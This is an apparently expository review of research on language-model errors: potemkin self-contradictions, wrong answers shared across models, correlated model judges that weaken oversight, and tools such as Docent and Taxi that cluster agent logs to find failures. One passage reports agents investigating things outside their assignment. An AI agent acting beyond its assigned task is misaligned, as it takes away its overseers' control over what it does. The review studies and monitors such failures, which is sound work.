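The benchmark required human labels for examples from particular subjects, so Mancoridis and colleagues automated the search for potemkins to cover more subjects. They started with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam dataset. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions and answer them. It then graded each answer in a separate query. Because some models might mark every answer correct, each model also had to write a version of the answer with a subtle error and grade that version. Any grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin.

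Suppose a model answers 100 of its own questions and gets 30 wrong. When grading, it rejects 20 of those 30 and also 5 of the 70 correct answers. It has disagreed with itself 25 times, and each time either the answer or the grade was wrong. It also accepted ten wrong answers, which the procedure doesn't detect. The observed 25 is therefore a lower bound on the number of cases with a mistake, which is actually 35.

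In one case, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. When asked to grade this answer, the model marked it wrong. The answer was right, since the two people share great-great-grandparents, so the model's mistake was in the grading.

The overall rate was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. But they had doubled this figure too, and the argument for a lower bound applies to the undoubled share. It therefore shows that at least 31% of the cases involved a mistake, not 62%. The result is also not a lower bound for the 32-concept benchmark, because that benchmark used different questions.

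More importantly, the procedure counts every mistake as a misunderstanding. Some could be slips in arithmetic, and others could come from badly written questions. Under the grading prompt, a model was to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so it might reject a correct answer over a minor flaw in the explanation. A model might also fail to insert an error when asked to, and then rightly accept the answer. The 31% is therefore a lower bound on mistakes, but it is a lower bound on misunderstandings only if every mistake is a misunderstanding.

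The LessWrong post points out that reasoning models did no better on this test, although they contradicted themselves less in the other. For example, o3-mini had an incoherence score of 0.03 but a potemkin rate of 0.66. The deliberate errors in this test may explain the difference. Roughly half of the answers were meant to be wrong, so a model that accepted every answer would score about 1. Models that are good at recognising their own clear examples could still overlook subtle errors. Separate results for the normal and altered answers would show whether this was the reason.

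Some models may also have seen the original exam questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classifies 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated and reports that rewording questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. A model that remembers an answer can pass a keystone question without interpreting the concept at all, so its failure on a related question would not be evidence of an unusual misunderstanding.

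### Do models misunderstand as people do?

Human exams would be more trustworthy if models made the same mistakes as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested whether they do by giving short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one scenario, a drink or dish is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether it gets warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When it was stew, fewer than 1% did, although the stew was also on the table.

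People answered 71% of the questions correctly. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. The models had trouble with many of the same scenarios. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model gemma-4-12b preferred the correct answer.

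To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Switching off heads that responded to the particular objects in a scenario reduced the model's similarity to people more than switching off random heads did. Switching off heads that responded to relations, such as "north of", reduced it less than switching off random ones. The model's human-like mistakes therefore depended on details that should have been irrelevant. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching, though they could intervene only on the models.

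These results weaken the claim that only models misapply rules they know, but they don't show that human exams are valid for models. When a question has two possible answers, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer, whatever the reason. The most accurate models also resembled people less. GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90%, partly because they avoided mistakes that people often made. We know less about the misunderstandings behind their remaining mistakes.

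The kinds of mistakes a model makes are more informative than the number. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorts people's and models' errors on grid puzzles into seven categories and finds a similar mix in both. Selecting the wrong attribute accounted for 61% of Qwen 3.5-27B's errors. But order effects, where an answer depends on what came before, were weaker and less consistent in the models. The comparison is also limited because a language model sorted the errors, and two errors in the same broad category can come from different misunderstandings.

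### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced all the models in the potemkin study. Apparently no one has published a repeat of either of its procedures on models from late 2025 or 2026, so its rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on everyday scenarios, but Studdiford and Lupyan didn't first ask the models to define anything, so that result doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 misapplies concepts it can define correctly.

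The closest later test is *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which compares how well GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini describe a strategy with how well they carry it out in a Hotelling market, where competing sellers choose where to position themselves. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but acted correctly in only one of 135 cases. However, both models are small and usually got the description wrong as well, whereas the potemkin study started from much better descriptions.

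GPT-5-mini did better. In one of five conditions, it described the right strategy and acted correctly equally often, in 25.9% of cases each, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed completely. But the correct descriptions and correct actions may not have come from the same cases. The paper also reports a gap of 14.8% for this condition, which appears to be the share of cases with a correct description and a wrong action. With 27 cases per condition, that would mean seven correct descriptions and seven correct actions, but only three cases with both. On this reading, GPT-5-mini would have carried out eight of the 36 strategies it described correctly across all five conditions.

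## Wrong answers shared by many language models

The potemkin study looked for conflicts among a single model's answers. Researchers can also check whether different models make the same mistakes, which matters to anyone using one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option much more often than chance would predict. The models may have absorbed a human misconception if people pick that option too. Otherwise, the models may share a mistake of their own, or the question may be faulty.

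### Agreement when both models are wrong

The measure is the share of questions missed by both models on which they chose the same wrong option. It resembles the misclassification agreement that Xu and colleagues used for images, but doesn't correct for chance. Unlike error consistency (κ), it depends on which wrong answers the models gave, but it doesn't show how often both models get the same question wrong.

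Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. From Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, they took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. From Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face and a third of the time on Helm. On average, they agreed 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

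Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the Helm questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, but it is hard to see how separately developed models could match so closely.

In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves and correlated the models' deviations from the human ratings. The correlations were also high, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But if a human rating is too harsh, every model appears too generous for that pair, which raises the correlation even if the models' own errors are unrelated.

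### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, agreement was 0.066 higher for two models from the same company and 0.076 higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, agreement was 0.022 higher for two models from the same company, and information on architecture was not consistently available. For the résumés, the company effect was not statistically significant.

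Agreement also varied with the models' accuracy. The table shows the agreement the regression predicts for two models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures). "High" and "low" mean accuracy one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
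| One high, one low | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both low | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The effect is large on Helm but small on Hugging Face, where two weak models agree almost as much as two average ones. The regression explains 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face, which means it leaves out much of what makes two models agree.

### A measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as κ, but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

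$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where *D* is the set of questions and *o* runs over the options for question *x*. The expected agreement uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. It assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With *m* options per question,

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

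Suppose two models answer two questions with four options each, and A is always correct. On the first question, both models give A 90% and B 10%. On the second, both give A 30% and B 70%. The observed agreement is 0.82 on the first question and 0.58 on the second, or 0.70 on average. Each model gives the correct option 60% on average, so the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41, and CAPA is 0.49. If the second model put its 70% on C instead of B on the second question, CAPA would fall to 0.07. κ would be 1 in both cases, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

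The two models in the first version are identical, but their CAPA is well below 1 because two random picks from the same probabilities often differ. If both models became fully confident in their top answers, CAPA would rise to 1 even though those answers stayed the same.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA increases as models become more capable, which fits the Helm results. The models' greater confidence could explain part of the increase, but the researchers report consistent trends with other similarity measures.

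### Faulty questions can produce the same trend

As models become more accurate, questions with a wrong answer key may account for a larger share of their remaining errors. Suppose that 5 of 100 four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct. Two models each choose the truly correct option 60% of the time, independently, and otherwise choose one of the other three at random. Both will be marked wrong on about 19 questions, and they will give the same answer on 37% of these, close to the third expected by chance. If each chooses the truly correct option 90% of the time, both will be marked wrong on fewer than six questions, and they will give the same answer on 78% of these. CAPA, calculated from their chosen answers, rises from 0.03 to 0.28, even though their real mistakes are no more alike than before.

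Errors in the answer key matter more on some tests than on others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of estimation questions and flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible errors. Removing these changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so a bad key was not the main cause of the models' shared errors on that test. A bad key also can't easily explain why text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 both got 22% of Helm questions wrong.

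A question can also be unfair even when its answer key is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten hardest. Two depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and one on a court ruling too recent for their training data. One was ambiguous, one concerned a contested doctrine, and one had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". In two others, the correct answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option. Only this last pattern looks much like a shared tendency of the models, and students may well have it too.

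### When one wrong option attracts everyone

Test writers usually try to make wrong options tempting, and some will be more tempting than others. Suppose that on every four-option question, 75% of the models that fail choose one particular wrong option, 15% choose another and 10% choose the third. If the models choose independently, two of them will agree with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.595,$$

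which is almost exactly the Helm average. Once we know the question, one model's answer tells us nothing more about another's. The uniform baseline of a third would nevertheless count 0.26 of this agreement as unexplained. CAPA has the same limitation, because its expected agreement also spreads errors evenly.

Models choose some wrong options more often than others. Each question in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) had one wrong option written by a person and two generated by a model. Across 7,645 errors by 17 models, the human-written option accounted for 22.1%, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. This preference alone would raise expected agreement only from 0.33 to about 0.35. Agreement near 0.60 would require models to favour particular wrong options on particular questions.

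*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a better baseline to compare GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models can choose some answer letters more often than others (GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time). To estimate how much agreement this alone would produce, Ding repeatedly shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, keeping the number of times it chose each letter the same.

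| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share after shuffling | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Letter preferences therefore don't explain the agreement, at least for the first two models. But each row is based on 12 to 15 questions, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. All four models got six of the questions wrong, including one where they all chose D and the answer key listed B. If three of Haiku's ten shared errors came from faulty keys, its agreement would be 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Shuffling also separates each answer from its question, so it doesn't correct for wrong options with tempting content.

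Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried to correct for content. Nikhil Garg is an author of both this study and the original one. They reanalysed the leaderboard data with a model from educational testing, item response theory, in which the probability that model *j* handles item *i* correctly is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $a_i$ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function Φ converts the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each pairing of a question with an option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option had its own difficulty. When they removed the agreement that these difficulties predict, the remaining correlations between models were much smaller, and some were slightly negative.

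This is weaker evidence against the original finding than it seems, because the analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the same models it is testing. If every model makes the same peculiar mistake on a question, the analysis treats that question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting only the OpenAI models. The correlations between those models almost disappeared, even though related models are the most likely to share errors, and rose again as other companies' models were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

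The paper concludes that the Helm data can't distinguish independent models from models so alike that the data don't reveal their similarity. In the Hugging Face data, it found two clusters that followed the models' developers and families more than the questions' subjects, and it takes this as evidence that the models share some behaviour beyond what question difficulty explains. This seems right, though clusters by family are weaker evidence that models from unrelated developers have converged.

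### Do people choose the same wrong options?

Human answers give independent evidence of which wrong options are tempting. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions with records of how many students chose each option, and used them to test Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the models saw all the options and answered with a letter, 49% to 59% of their errors were the students' most common wrong choice, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. When the researchers scored each option's text separately, without showing the others, the share was 39% to 44%. The first format is the fairer comparison because students also see all the options together.

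Students who make a mistake don't always choose the most common wrong option either, so 59% isn't necessarily low. Liu and colleagues also give an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong option by the share who chose the most common one. The different models' scores are consistent with each other if the second most common wrong option attracts a little under 60% as many students as the first, and the third about 30% as many. On this estimate, a student who errs would choose the most common wrong option roughly half the time, which is about as often as the models do.

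The same shares imply that if two models chose wrong options independently, at the rates students do, they would pick the same wrong option on about 0.40 of the questions both got wrong. This is above the one third expected from random choice but well below the 0.60 on Helm. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the average shares hide questions where one wrong option dominates. Still, it suggests that human misconceptions explain only part of the agreement between models. Calculating both figures on the same questions would be a much better test.

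*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used a stricter measure, and its results are less favourable to the models. It compared the probabilities that 18 models gave to the answer options with students' answers to 1,053 questions from American school tests and Cambridge English reading exams. The researchers adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students as well as possible. Their baseline gave the correct option the same probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models significantly beat this baseline, and only on one group of English reading questions.

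Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the models don't reproduce how students' answers are spread over the wrong options. But their measure also covers the correct option, so a model could score worse than the baseline because it misestimates how hard a question is for students. Comparing only the wrong options would show whether their conclusion holds.

Models also have some difficulty predicting students' errors when asked to. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model identified the most common wrong option 50.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models simulate whole groups of students, and the simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31% to 47% of questions. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong options written by models resemble one another but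 generally don't resemble those written by people. Models may therefore share a concept of a plausible mistake that differs from people's.

Models may also have seen the answers to well-known tests in training. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 21 physics questions that had never been online. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each question 30 times and compared the answers with those of 267 students. The models averaged 73%, 89% and 97%, and the students 62%.

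The models' failures were often unlike the students'. On one question about combining velocities, 84% of students were right, while GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option all 30 times. Most of the models' failures came from misreading the drawings, not from poor physics. Wording also affected the results. On a question that 87% of students answered correctly in Italian, GPT-5.2 failed 97% of the time when the English translation used "comoving" and 20% of the time when it used "attached".

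Tufino and colleagues conclude that models converge on a single wrong option, whereas students' errors are more spread out. The comparison is uneven, because 30 answers from one model are more like one student taking the test 30 times than like 30 students. The content of the errors is more informative than their concentration. The models misread drawings that students usually wouldn't, so these mistakes are probably not human misconceptions. The mistakes also weren't widely shared between models, as all three had serious trouble with only one of the 21 questions.

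### Errors without answer options

Models also share errors on questions that have no answer options, where tempting options can't be the cause. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probability forecasts on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.77 on average between models, and at 0.78 after he removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. He compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work, and likens the three models to a single forecaster with noise.

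This conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters who know nothing give unrelated forecasts that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's own noise adds 0.04. Their errors therefore correlate at 0.25/0.29 = 0.86, higher than the models' 0.77. Human forecasters' errors might also correlate far above 0.3 if Spiro measured them the same way on the same questions. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no would remove the effect.

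Spiro also compared the models' biases with people's across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the two correlated at 0.87, which he interprets as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. After its release, the correlation was −0.28. With only five data points, neither figure is reliable.

The estimation questions in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* give better evidence because they ask for rough numerical answers instead of offering a list of options. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.827 across questions. Extreme quantities accounted for part of this correlation, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 in analyses that limited their influence and removed the overall trend with magnitude. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

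Shared training data could still explain that last result, because companies all train on large amounts of the same public text, and unrelated model families could learn the same mistakes from it. It could also explain the company and architecture effects that Kim and colleagues found, though related models also share training methods and sometimes parameters. Training two similar models on texts that don't overlap and comparing their errors would separate the effect of data from the effects of these other similarities.

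Kim and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that different models develop similar internal representations. Other researchers have translated one model's representations into another's. But as Klabunde and colleagues point out, similar outputs can come from different representations, so shared errors alone are weak evidence of similar representations. Any similarity would also need an explanation, which could again be the training data.

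### Majority votes

A majority vote among the 15 models in the Colombian law study was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75% individually, so if their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the vote with 90.5%.

The majority vote of the 15 models beat 11 of them and was almost ten percentage points better than the average model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. Voting would be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best, but someone who did know would get better results by using that model alone.

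They also report that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They give no chance baseline for this figure, and the right one depends on how they calculated it. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed would always score 100%. If two models failed and chose at random, the expected score would be 67%. The low accuracy of the vote is therefore clearer evidence of shared errors than the 87%.

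At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on $1 - 0.75^{15}$ = 98.7% of them. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't show that any combination of these models could identify the right answer, though Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the models collectively know it.

### Models that grade other models

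Companies and researchers often use one language model to grade another, because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge model marks answers as correct when they match its own. It answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, the judge will mark 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct, four more than it should. A stronger model answers 90 questions correctly; it and the judge are both right on 76 and both wrong on 6. If they choose the same wrong option on 4 of those 6, the judge will mark only 80 of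 the stronger model's answers as correct. The true gap between the weaker and stronger models is 30 percentage points, but the gap in the judge's scores is 16.

Most judges read an answer and its reasoning instead of comparing letters, so they could notice a mistake that they would have made themselves. But studies of judge panels also find shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, 51 in total, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, a panel of *k* judges contains about as much independent evidence as

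$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The correlations between the judges' errors include the effect of hard items, so they don't show that the judges reason alike. A unanimous wrong verdict is equally misleading whether it comes from a shared habit or a tempting answer, but the remedy depends on the cause, because replacing the judges won't fix a faulty question. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers.

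They also simulated the effect of shared judgements on hiring. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and even if all 20 employers had used the same perfectly accurate ranking, 75% would have got no interview. Counting only the rejected applicants whom people had rated as suitable would show how much of the exclusion came from shared errors.

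## Finding repeated failures in the records of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a file search and reading the results before it decides what to do next. The records of a company's agents can contain millions of steps, far more than anyone can read, and the agents' success rate doesn't show why they fail. Researchers therefore sort the records into groups and count the failures that recur. The counts depend on how they draw the groups, and a human reader might not recognise a common "failure".

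### From five records to a failure rate

Suppose an agent has to replace every use of an old function, `old_save`, in a program. Here are five invented records of its attempts:

| Record | Raw text, shortened | Summary | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "old_svae". No matches. "Done." | Misspells the search and stops | A |
| 2 | Searches the wrong folder. No matches. "Done." | Searches in the wrong place and stops | A |
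| 3 | Replaces three uses, then searches again. No matches. "Done." | Replaces every use and checks | B |
| 4 | The test program is missing. Runs the same command four times and gives up. | Repeats a failing command | C |
| 5 | A file is too large to open. Tries to open it six times and gives up. | Repeats a failing command | C |

A language model writes the summaries. A program then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. Someone reads the clusters and labels them: A is "stops after a faulty search", B is "completes the task" and C is "repeats a failing command". A and C each contain two of the five records, so each failure occurs in 40% of records and the overall failure rate is 80%.

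An algorithm could easily merge A and B, because all three of their records end with an empty search and the word "done". If the analyst labels the merged cluster "stops after an empty search" and counts it as a failure, the overall failure rate rises to 100%. If the analyst gives it a harmless-sounding label and doesn't count it as a failure, the rate falls to 40%. Merging A and C instead would leave the rate at 80%, but the report would list one failure, "mishandles tool results", at 80% instead of two at 40% each. A developer might then look for a single fix when the two problems need different ones.

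*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models that solve puzzles together, lists 48 descriptions of failures under "failed to confirm wall layout", mostly from a maze, and 109 under "moved without confirming layout", mostly from a cube puzzle. The two clusters could count as one failure with 157 cases, since in both the models failed to check a layout, or as two failures that need different instructions.

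### Docent and Taxi

One way to sort records is to have a language model read them all. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this, from the research organisation Transluce, for finding broken tasks and unexpected behaviour. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model checks each record separately for a behaviour the user describes, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and a second step clusters the results, for example by cause. The tool can keep splitting clusters until each is specific enough for a developer to act on, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a similar open-source tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs.

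The search is top-down at first, because someone has to define the behaviour. This can be difficult. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* points out that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. Docent therefore turns the user's description into a detailed rubric before a model applies it.

Dar (2026) argues in *Taxi* that having a language model read every record is too expensive for companies whose agents run constantly. His system, developed at Rival Research, starts from the bottom up and clusters individual steps, so it can find a fault in a run that ended well. The simplest version has four stages:

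1. The program splits each record into steps and computes an embedding for each one.
2. It groups the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns each step to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A language model reads a small sample of steps near each centre and names the cluster.
4. New steps join the cluster with the nearest centre, without another call to a language model.

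This version puts every step in a cluster, including steps that don't fit any of them well. It also names each cluster without considering the others, so two clusters can get almost the same name. In a more careful version, a coding agent usually starts with 8 to 30 clusters and reads steps from the edge of each one as well as the centre. If the steps at the edge show a different activity, the agent splits the cluster. It also merges clusters that have the same theme, and names all the clusters together.

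The coding agent can also define a cluster by a text pattern, such as an error message, or by a written description. To assign steps by description, Taxi uses a decision model, a cheaper kind of model that chooses between fixed options without writing an explanation. One option is "none of these", so a step can stay unassigned. Dar describes this method as experimental.

Dar reports five problems that users found with Taxi. In one, a large cluster of searches had returned nothing because a tool was silently rejecting valid search patterns. The agents often found another way to complete their tasks, so success rates wouldn't have revealed the fault. In another, agents had investigated things outside their assignment. These cases show that clustering can help people find real problems, but they are anecdotes, and Dar doesn't say how many clusters did not point to a real problem.

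### Four agents and 2,737 security warnings

The main demonstration uses SastBench, a benchmark that Dar co-authored. It contains warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws, and an agent has to decide whether each one points to a real vulnerability or is a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 worked through 2,737 warnings, producing 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps.

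All four agents were wrong on 574 warnings, whereas about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository. The benchmark labels 5% of that repository's warnings as real, but the agents called 58% of the repository's warnings vulnerable. Dar notes that the code they cited looks exploitable, so the labels may be wrong. Outside this repository, all four agents were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65.

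The expected figure of 120 implies that the agents misjudged roughly 46% of the warnings. Since 89% of the warnings are labelled false alarms, an agent that always answered "false alarm" would have been wrong on only 11%. Most of the agents' errors were therefore false alarms that they took for real vulnerabilities.

Dar built two taxonomies of the same steps. The first has 29 categories and uses text patterns to sort steps by what the agent was doing. The second has 36 categories and sorts steps mainly by what the code was about. In the second, agents were correct about a quarter of the time on some kinds of web-page and network code, but almost always correct on code they had identified as third-party or not in production. Dar checked that a few large code changes didn't explain the gap, and that real vulnerabilities were rare in every category.

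The large differences in accuracy may also come from how Dar sorted the runs. Dar assigned each run to a category by its final step, where the agent explains its verdict. An agent that writes "this is only test code" usually goes on to answer "false alarm", and most warnings are false alarms. The categories may therefore partly sort the runs by their answers. Sorting the warnings by the original code, before any agent saw it, would avoid this problem.

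Taxi also searched for smaller mistakes within runs. A decision model scored 11,760 steps, and the system built 28 categories from the 594 that looked most like mistakes. Claude repeated, unchanged, a call that had already failed or returned an answer 2.6 times per 1,000 steps, while the other three agents did so 10.5 to 11.4 times. Dar calls these rates lower bounds because the system categorised only about 5% of the steps, but that holds only if nearly all the categorised steps were mistakes. He reports no comparison with human labels.

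Taxi's category "concluding from a failed or empty lookup" shows why such a comparison matters. Taxi counts this as a mistake, but in a separate analysis, three of the agents called 36% of false alarms vulnerable when they gave a verdict straight after a failed lookup, down from 47%. Their verdicts on real vulnerabilities didn't change. An empty result seems to have been useful evidence for these agents, at least sometimes. A human reader would probably want to separate the sensible conclusions from the careless ones, like records 1 and 3 in the invented example.

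Dar compared the agents' strategies by counting how often each behaviour occurred in a run. Two different models working on the same warning had a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts were just 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. Dar concludes that the errors come from the agents' judgement and not from how they investigate. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and still disagreed. But counts of behaviours can't show whether two agents generally read the same lines or noticed the same things, so the similarity scores are weaker evidence for Dar's conclusion than this example is.

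### A taxonomy built by human readers

People can also create the categories by reading records. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for systems in which several language models divide up a task. Expert annotators read 150 records without starting from a fixed list of failures. They noted what went wrong, compared their notes and grouped them into categories, an approach that social scientists call grounded theory.

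To test the definitions, annotators labelled five records independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. They did this for three rounds, with new records each time, and reached a Cohen's κ of 0.88. Cohen's κ corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency but compares the labels themselves. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The failures include repeating a step and ignoring another agent's input.

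A κ of 0.88 is high, but the people who reached it had worked out the definitions together. Agreement was lower in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), with a κ of 0.62. Its three annotators practised with four categories derived from MAST, then chose the main category for each failure. Choosing the main fault is also harder than marking every fault that applies, because one mistake often leads to another. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which built its own taxonomy for research agents, reports a κ of 0.85 after five rounds of revision.

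Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records. The model's labels matched the experts' in 94% of cases, with a κ of 0.77. Without worked examples in its instructions, κ was 0.58.

The 94% is high partly because most kinds of failure are absent from most records. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce 74% agreement. If the 94% counts a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 14 kinds, and the model and the experts marked failures equally often, an average record would contain about 2.2 kinds of failure. The model would then disagree with the experts on about 0.8 of the 14 decisions per record, and a labeller that never marked any failure would still agree with them about 85% of the time.

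Checks on other model labellers give similar results. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) also used MAST and reports 87.5% agreement on the main failure. In *MASIF* (2026), two people reviewed 73 failures that Gemini 3.1 Pro had marked in 45 records. Both kept 64 of them, and none were rejected by both. They also found 21 that the model had missed. If all 21 were real, the model found at most 78% of the failures.

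The reviewers in *MASIF* knew what the model had marked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Both annotators found only five of the 21 extra failures. A better test would have people label the records before seeing the model's answers, and would report the human–human agreement ceiling for those records.

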